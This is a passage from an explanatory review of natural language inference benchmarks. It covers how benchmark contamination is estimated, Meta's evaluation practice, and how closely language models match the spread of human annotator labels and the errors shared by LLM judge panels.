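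On ANLI nearly every item had a match, and at the lowest threshold the EPG rose sharply. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of clean items left, since the EPG moved erratically as they added more. They are probably right that the estimate is noisy. If 95% of the 1,200 items were flagged, for example, only 60 would remain, and the margin of error on the clean score would be about 13 points either way. But that much noise could just as easily hide a real gain as produce a false one.

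### How far does the contamination result reach?

The method, ConTAM, comes from *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) by Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, including Esiobu and Hupkes. They used it to compare four ways of scoring overlap on 13 benchmarks and seven models. The benchmarks did not include NLI.

The method can find contamination. Singh and colleagues estimated that contamination raised the score of the 65-billion-parameter version of the first Llama by 18 points on the coding test HumanEval and by 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They also found that COPA and SIQA, two tests of common sense, behave like MNLI. Up to about half of their items had matches, with no significant effect on any model's score. A near-zero EPG on MNLI, SNLI and αNLI is therefore meaningful evidence, at least for a model that can do the task.

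*Lost in Inference* counts all the matching runs in an item, even if they come from unrelated documents, but Singh and colleagues generally got better results in that comparison by counting only the longest match. With that version, they found a significant gain for 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with between 33 and 37 for the other three. On two sets of maths problems and one of programming tasks, they found a gain only with that version.

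The choice probably matters most for ANLI, because its premises are whole passages, which can score high from stock phrases scattered across the training data. The two ways of scoring should differ less for SNLI, because its captions are short and a leaked caption would usually also be the longest match.

Singh and colleagues also warn that their method can't distinguish real contamination from false alarms when it flags almost all of a benchmark, and they recommend inspecting the items by hand when that happens. Meta applied the method to Llama 3 but gave no estimate for several benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, because it found too many matches. ANLI has the same problem at low thresholds, so the safest conclusion is that its contamination is unknown.

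The 8B model's result is also weak evidence, because a model that scores at chance on MNLI evidently hasn't benefited from any leaked answers, but a better one might have. Singh and colleagues found that larger models gained more from contamination in about half the cases they examined. On the maths and programming sets, the Pythia models, which are smaller and weaker than Llama, gained nothing from the matches in their training data, while some of the Llama models did. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the 70B run.

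Both runs used the team's custom training mix. The high scores in the paper come from the released Llama and Mistral models, which were trained on other data and were not part of this check. Madaan and colleagues write that contamination doesn't cause the high scores, but their experiment shows only that it did not raise the scores of two other models of similar design. Extending the result to Llama 3.1 requires assuming that Meta's full training data was no more contaminated than the custom mix.

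Matching test items against the pretraining data would also miss the more ordinary advantage of having trained on the benchmarks' training sets. MNLI and SNLI come with hundreds of thousands of labelled training pairs, and a model pretrained on them would learn the annotators' conventions without seeing any test items.

### The place of the paper in Meta's evaluation work

*Lost in Inference* is one of a series of evaluation papers that Hupkes wrote with changing groups of colleagues at Meta and elsewhere. Meta soon used their methods on its main models. When it evaluated Llama 3 in 2024, it reported confidence intervals using the formula above and estimated contamination with the ConTAM approach. For HellaSwag, it flagged 85% of the items as contaminated and estimated that contamination raised scores by 14 to 15 points for all three model sizes.

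Meta tested the Llama 3 base models on common sense, knowledge, reading comprehension, mathematics, code and long texts, and on several adversarial sets, but not on NLI. The closest task was paraphrase detection, where a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing.

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, February 2025), by some of the same researchers, examined whether benchmark scores predict human ratings of models' answers. The team had 2,104 paid annotators compare answers from four chat versions of Llama 2, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with those of GPT-3.5. The comparisons covered more than 11,000 single questions and 2,000 longer conversations, and at least three people judged each one. The team then compared the ratings with 160 benchmark scores, many of them for single subjects within MMLU. Most of the scores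 correlated strongly with the human ratings, but ratings for safety and for resistance to harmful or dishonest requests tended to fall as benchmark scores rose.

None of the five NLI sets was among the 160 benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues chose benchmarks largely by looking at what the developers of leading models report, and NLI had fallen out of release papers. Including it might have shown whether it was worth bringing back, but might not have settled much. The study had only four models of increasing size, so any score that rises with size will correlate well with any rating that does the same, and NLI scores do rise with size.

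Hupkes's next benchmark, *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), has 500 questions in each of 31 languages about matters of local interest, such as a singer who is famous only in Sweden. The model has to write a short answer that exactly matches an accepted one. Half of the questions are in a blind test set, partly to prevent contamination. On the development half, the best of the 11 models tested, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 34.4%, just ahead of the Llama 3.1 405B base model at 34.3%. That leaves far more room for improvement than any of the NLI benchmarks had at the time.

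Hupkes and Bogoychev also say they wanted a new benchmark because older multilingual sets often don't suit models that generate text piece by piece, and few people use them to evaluate recent models. One of their examples is XNLI, the multilingual counterpart of MNLI. Five months earlier, Hupkes had co-written a favourable assessment of MNLI itself. The two positions are compatible, since part of the complaint about XNLI concerns its coverage of languages, but it doesn't look as if the group was pushing to bring NLI back.

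Meta's later model releases show no sign of a return to natural language inference benchmarks either. The benchmark table on Meta's *Llama 4* page covers images, documents, code, general knowledge, translation from long texts and a multilingual MMLU. When it announced the models, Meta highlighted the mathematics test MATH-500 and the science test GPQA Diamond.

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Kahn, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, 2026). None of the tests described in Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* is an NLI benchmark. They include expert-level exam questions, medical cases, charts, software repairs and web research. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, from July 2026, groups its capability tests into agents, coding, health, multimodal tasks and reasoning,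 and its summary tables of safety results contain no NLI either.

These reports describe finished models that Meta has tuned for users. Madaan and colleagues recommended NLI mainly for developing base models, and companies rarely publish the scores they track during a training run. Meta could be using NLI for that purpose, but there is no public evidence that it does.

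## How close do models come to the spread of human answers?

On the MNLI item about Liddy's campaign, 66 of 100 people chose entailment, 32 chose neutral and 2 chose contradiction. Accuracy depends only on a model's top answer, so a model that gives entailment a probability of 0.66 scores the same as one that gives it 0.99. Madaan and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities a model gives the three labels with the shares of people who chose them. Their reason is that many people with different preferences now use the same models, so it matters what a model does when a question has no single correct answer.

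### Is disagreement information or error?

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that annotators usually give their best judgment and that much of the variation between them is legitimate, because a sentence can be ambiguous, an annotator can be unsure, or more than one answer can be right. Keeping only the majority label discards this variation. Plank, who later co-wrote *Lost in Inference*, wants researchers to publish every annotator's label and to evaluate models on more than their top answer.

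Plank accepts that some differences are errors, such as lapses of attention, and says that researchers had largely overlooked the problem of telling errors from genuine variation. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, including Plank, attempted this in *VariErr NLI* (2024). Four annotators labelled 500 of the disputed MNLI items in ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own explanation.

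In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. The four annotators had used all three labels. On a second look, only "neutral" was judged correct, because the premise gives no upper limit on the price.

By this test, 37.6% of the items had at least one error. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so roughly a third of the extra labels disappeared. When the other three annotators decided which explanations were valid, the average fell to 1.28, which means some items still had more than one label. This stricter test probably overcounts errors, since a majority of annotators can reject a legitimate minority reading.

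ChaosNLI had no such second round. Nie and colleagues report that its annotators' accuracy on the hidden easy items levelled off at around 92%. If people make mistakes about as often on the real items, several of the 100 labels on a typical item are wrong, and a model that matched the human label distribution exactly would reproduce those errors.

People can also understand an item the same way and still label it differently. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the explanations from VariErr and a smaller dataset, LiveNLI, into eight kinds of reasoning. In one item, the premise is that an author began with some hunches about agency management, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Two annotators gave the same reason for their labels, that the premise doesn't specify this, but one chose neutral and the other chose contradiction.

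Annotators also had different labeling habits. Across the VariErr items, one chose neutral 44% of the time and another nearly 60%. The distribution of human labels therefore depends partly on who the annotators are, though individual habits average out better among 100 annotators than among four.

Sentence structure seems to explain little of the disagreement. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, looked at words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only", which change the inferences a sentence supports. "Some dogs bark" implies "Some animals bark", but "No dogs bark" doesn't imply "No animals bark". Choi used a program to tag such words in the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items of ChaosNLI. Annotators disagreed slightly more about hypotheses that contained them, but the type of hypothesis explained only 3.3% to 3.6% of the variance in entropy. A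 model with 20 structural features explained 5.0%. Given one item with above-median disagreement and one below the median, a classifier picked the more disputed one 60.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Structure might explain more in ordinary NLI data, because the ChaosNLI items were all disputed to begin with.

### Measuring the gap

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions by measuring how far each is from their average. If *p* is the human label distribution, *q* the model distribution and *m* = (*p* + *q*) / 2, then

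JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ* / *mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log(*qᵢ* / *mᵢ*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1, with base-2 logarithms, when they don't overlap. The Jensen-Shannon distance is its square root.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 to the three answers to the Liddy item, while the human shares are 0.66, 0.32 and 0.02. The averages are 0.805, 0.18 and 0.015. With base-2 logarithms, the first sum is 0.085 and the second is 0.134. Adding half of each gives a divergence of 0.11, and the distance is its square root, 0.33.

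Nie and colleagues use "JSD" for the distance. Madaan and colleagues call JSD a divergence and give no formula, but they say they follow Nie and colleagues, so they may well have used the distance too. If they used the divergence instead, their comparison with the 2020 models fails, because the divergence is the square of the distance. A distance of 0.30 is a divergence of only 0.09, so the new models would look much closer to people even if nothing had improved. Comparisons among the 2024 models hold either way. So does the finding that they are far from human agreement, because the human figures are distances, and if the models' scores are divergences, converting them to distances would widen the gap.

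The base of the logarithm matters as well. The 2020 figures for an even guess fit the natural logarithm, which makes every distance about a sixth smaller than base 2 does. On that scale, these are the distances from the human answers to the Liddy item for four invented models:

| Entailment, neutral, contradiction | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.28 |
| one third each | 0.33 |
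| 1, 0, 0 | 0.37 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.80 |

A model that gives every answer equal probability comes closer to the spread of human answers here than one that puts all its probability on the most popular answer. A small distance from the human spread is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless it is well below the distance for equal probabilities.

### The results from 2020 and 2024

The table gives the average distances that Nie and colleagues found on the ChaosNLI items in 2020. The last row compares their two separate groups of annotators.

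| | MNLI items | SNLI items | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even guess | 0.302 | 0.383 | 0.321 |
| Best of nine fine-tuned models | 0.306 | 0.220 | 0.213 |
| Two groups of people | 0.070 | 0.061 | 0.042 |

On the MNLI items, all nine models were slightly further from people than an even guess.

The human figures are about as low as they could be. Two groups of 100 drawing their answers from the same distribution would differ by about 0.06 by chance with three possible answers, and by about 0.04 with two. The human figures also describe crowds rather than individuals. On the Liddy item, a person who gives one answer with certainty is at least 0.37 from the crowd, so a model can be "far from human" on this measure and still be closer to the crowd than an individual would be.

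In 2024, Madaan and colleagues found that all six of their models came closer to the spread of human answers than an even guess or BERT did. Larger models came closer than smaller ones, and the gap narrowed steadily as the team's own two models trained. But all the models still differed from people much more than two groups of people differ from each other. The abstract of *Lost in Inference* reverses this last result, saying that the *similarity* between models and people is "much higher" than between two human populations, when in fact the difference is higher.

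### Does scale bring models closer to people?

Madaan and colleagues write that their finding about size contradicts the 2020 study by Nie and colleagues, but it contradicts only the MNLI results. Nie and colleagues tested BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa in two sizes each. For all three models, the larger version was closer to the spread of human answers on SNLI and αNLI, and it was further away only on MNLI.

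A difference in training could explain the MNLI result. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned their NLI models on more than 900,000 pairs with a single label each, which rewards a model for putting nearly all its probability on one answer. A larger model may have learned to do that better. The base models in *Lost in Inference* had no such fine-tuning, so the two studies differ in training as well as in the size and quality of their models.

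*SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that single labels have this effect. The study trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to each item and training favours those with the highest reward. The model wrote its probabilities as text. Training rewarded one version for putting probability on the majority label and another for matching the human label distribution.

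| Training | Distance, MNLI items | Distance, SNLI items | Accuracy, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.376 | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| On majority labels | 0.510 | 0.445 | 69.9% |
| On human label distributions | 0.173 | 0.191 | 76.8% |

Training on majority labels made the model more accurate but moved it further from the spread of human answers. Across both sets combined, the distance rose from 0.375 to 0.477. Training on distributions cut the distance to 0.181 and improved accuracy even more.

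Wu and colleagues also gave disputed items a larger reward. Without this, the distance was 0.192, so most of the gain came from the distributions themselves. It isn't clear why the larger reward would help much, because their training method rescales the rewards within each item, which largely cancels any factor applied to all of that item's rewards.

A model doesn't need to be large to get a good result either. The comparison table in *SHALA-LLM* includes a 2022 method for predicting human label distributions, with distances of 0.197 on MNLI and 0.181 on SNLI. It also lists two methods that give a language model explanations of the possible labels. The one using a few explanations written by people reached a distance of 0.208, and the one using explanations written by a model reached 0.207. All of these distances are still more than twice those between two groups of people. Data for training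 this way is also hard to get, since most datasets have only three to five annotators per item, as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out.

### What do the probabilities mean?

In *Lost in Inference*, a model's letter probabilities can move closer to people's answers even if the model gets no better at inference. Early in training, a model may favour one letter whatever the question. If it goes from always choosing contradiction to guessing evenly, its distance on the Liddy item falls from 0.80 to 0.33. The team's own 8B model never scored above chance on MNLI or SNLI, so if its distance fell on those items, the most likely reason is a weakening preference for one letter. The finished models are better evidence because they beat an even guess. Changing the order of the options between prompts would help rule out this bias, but Madaan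 and colleagues don't describe doing so.

Even without a letter bias, the probabilities can be interpreted in two ways. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, point out that some researchers treat them as the model's confidence that it is right, and others as a prediction of how many people would choose each answer. On the Liddy item, a model with perfect knowledge of the crowd should give entailment 0.66 if the number predicts people's answers, but nearly 1 if it is the model's confidence that entailment is the majority label. If a model gives each answer one third, it is unclear whether it has found three plausible readings or has no basis for choosing.

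Baan and colleagues think a model's probabilities should represent human variation, and that a separate method should estimate when the model is likely to be wrong. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper that used ChaosNLI, objected to judging a model's confidence by how often the model matches the majority label on items where people disagree.

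Because of this ambiguity, the effect of scale could have a simpler explanation. A small model is often confident in an answer that few people chose, which produces very large distances. A larger model makes fewer such mistakes, so its average distance falls even if it has learned nothing about how people divide on the remaining items. A comparison of a small and a large model only on items where both give the same top answer would test this. If the large model were still closer to people, the case that scale helps models capture disagreement would be much stronger. Madaan and colleagues report no such comparison. Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking STS and NLI in Large Language Models* that large language models were overconfident and had difficulty capturing human disagreement.

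### Does reasoning help?

Newer models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) recorded the probabilities that seven open reasoning models gave each answer letter before and after they reasoned about ChaosNLI items. The probabilities moved closer to people's answers in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, even where accuracy fell, as it did on MNLI for five of the seven models.

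Chen and colleagues then inserted each model's reasoning into the other models. On MNLI, the reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy, but only 8.7% of the variation in how close the models' distributions came to people's. Which model read the text accounted for 83%. They suggest this is because the reasoning usually ends by naming an answer, which determines the top choice but gives little guidance on how to divide the remaining probability.

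The result about distributions is less secure than the one about accuracy, because of how Chen and colleagues calculated the probabilities. They divided each letter's raw score by the sum of the scores, instead of using the usual softmax. Raw scores of 20, 16 and 14 become 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28 by their method, but 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00 by softmax. Their method keeps every model's distribution nearly even, so neither the reasoning nor anything else can change it much. As a check, they applied softmax after dividing the scores by ten and got a similar result, but dividing by ten also flattens the distribution.

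Chen and colleagues define their score as a distance, but their figures look like squared distances, so they also shouldn't be compared with those from 2020. On MNLI, for example, the score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 0.093 to 0.080. If these are squared distances, an even guess across the labels would score about 0.09, though the same scores would suggest near-human agreement if they were plain distances.

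### Can a jury of models replace a panel of people?

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of another. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed using a panel of smaller models from different companies instead of one large judge. Across six datasets, their panel did better than a single large model, showed less bias towards its own family of models and cost less than a seventh as much.

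Madaan and colleagues say the gap between models and people has implications for such juries, but they don't elaborate. Presumably they mean that a panel of models may not represent the range of opinion that a panel of people would. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because it compares each model with people, and the value of a jury also depends on how much the models differ from one another. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge, when they all make the same mistakes.

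Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine leading models from seven families on three NLI datasets with 100 human labels per item. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' errors under the standard formula for correlated votes. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what independent voting would have achieved, and the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel in every condition. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when they used the correct answers.

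This doesn't refute Verga and colleagues, who used other tasks and compared their panel with one large judge. Some of the shared errors may also be reasonable answers. If nine models all choose a reading that 45 of 100 people share, they are all wrong by the majority label. But the jury's unanimous answer would hide a disagreement that a panel of people would have revealed.
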